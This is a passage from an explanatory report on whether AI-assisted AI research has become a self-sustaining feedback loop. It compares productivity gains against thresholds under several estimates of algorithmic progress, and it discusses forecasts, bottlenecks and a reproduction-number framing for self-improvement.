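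The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year while research effort triples. Estimates of how fast compute needs fall vary, so the table uses a range of them and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers fixed.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Source of the estimate | Threshold per index point |
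|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues at frontier scale, as Cunningham and colleagues cite them | 18% |
| 3 times | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 9% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, a guess | 7% |

At the faster rates, the 9% gain based on Anthropic staff's own estimate reaches or passes the threshold. A 4% gain does not pass any of the thresholds. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends mostly on how much the staff overestimate their gains, and the METR trial is a good reason to think they do.

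There are reasons to expect the loop to strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to be worth more as models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters was more cautious in August 2025, putting the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 8% to 20%.

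Bottlenecks could stop it, much as review has slowed software delivery. Many algorithmic gains have appeared only at larger scale, so more ideas may be of little use without more computing power to test them. AI agents already beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they fail most of the time on complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where answers are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

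The pace of progress may not show how strong the loop is either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can be below 1 while progress is fast for other reasons. So the lack of a sustained doubling at Anthropic is only weak evidence that the loop is weak. A direct measurement would need private company figures, such as the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.
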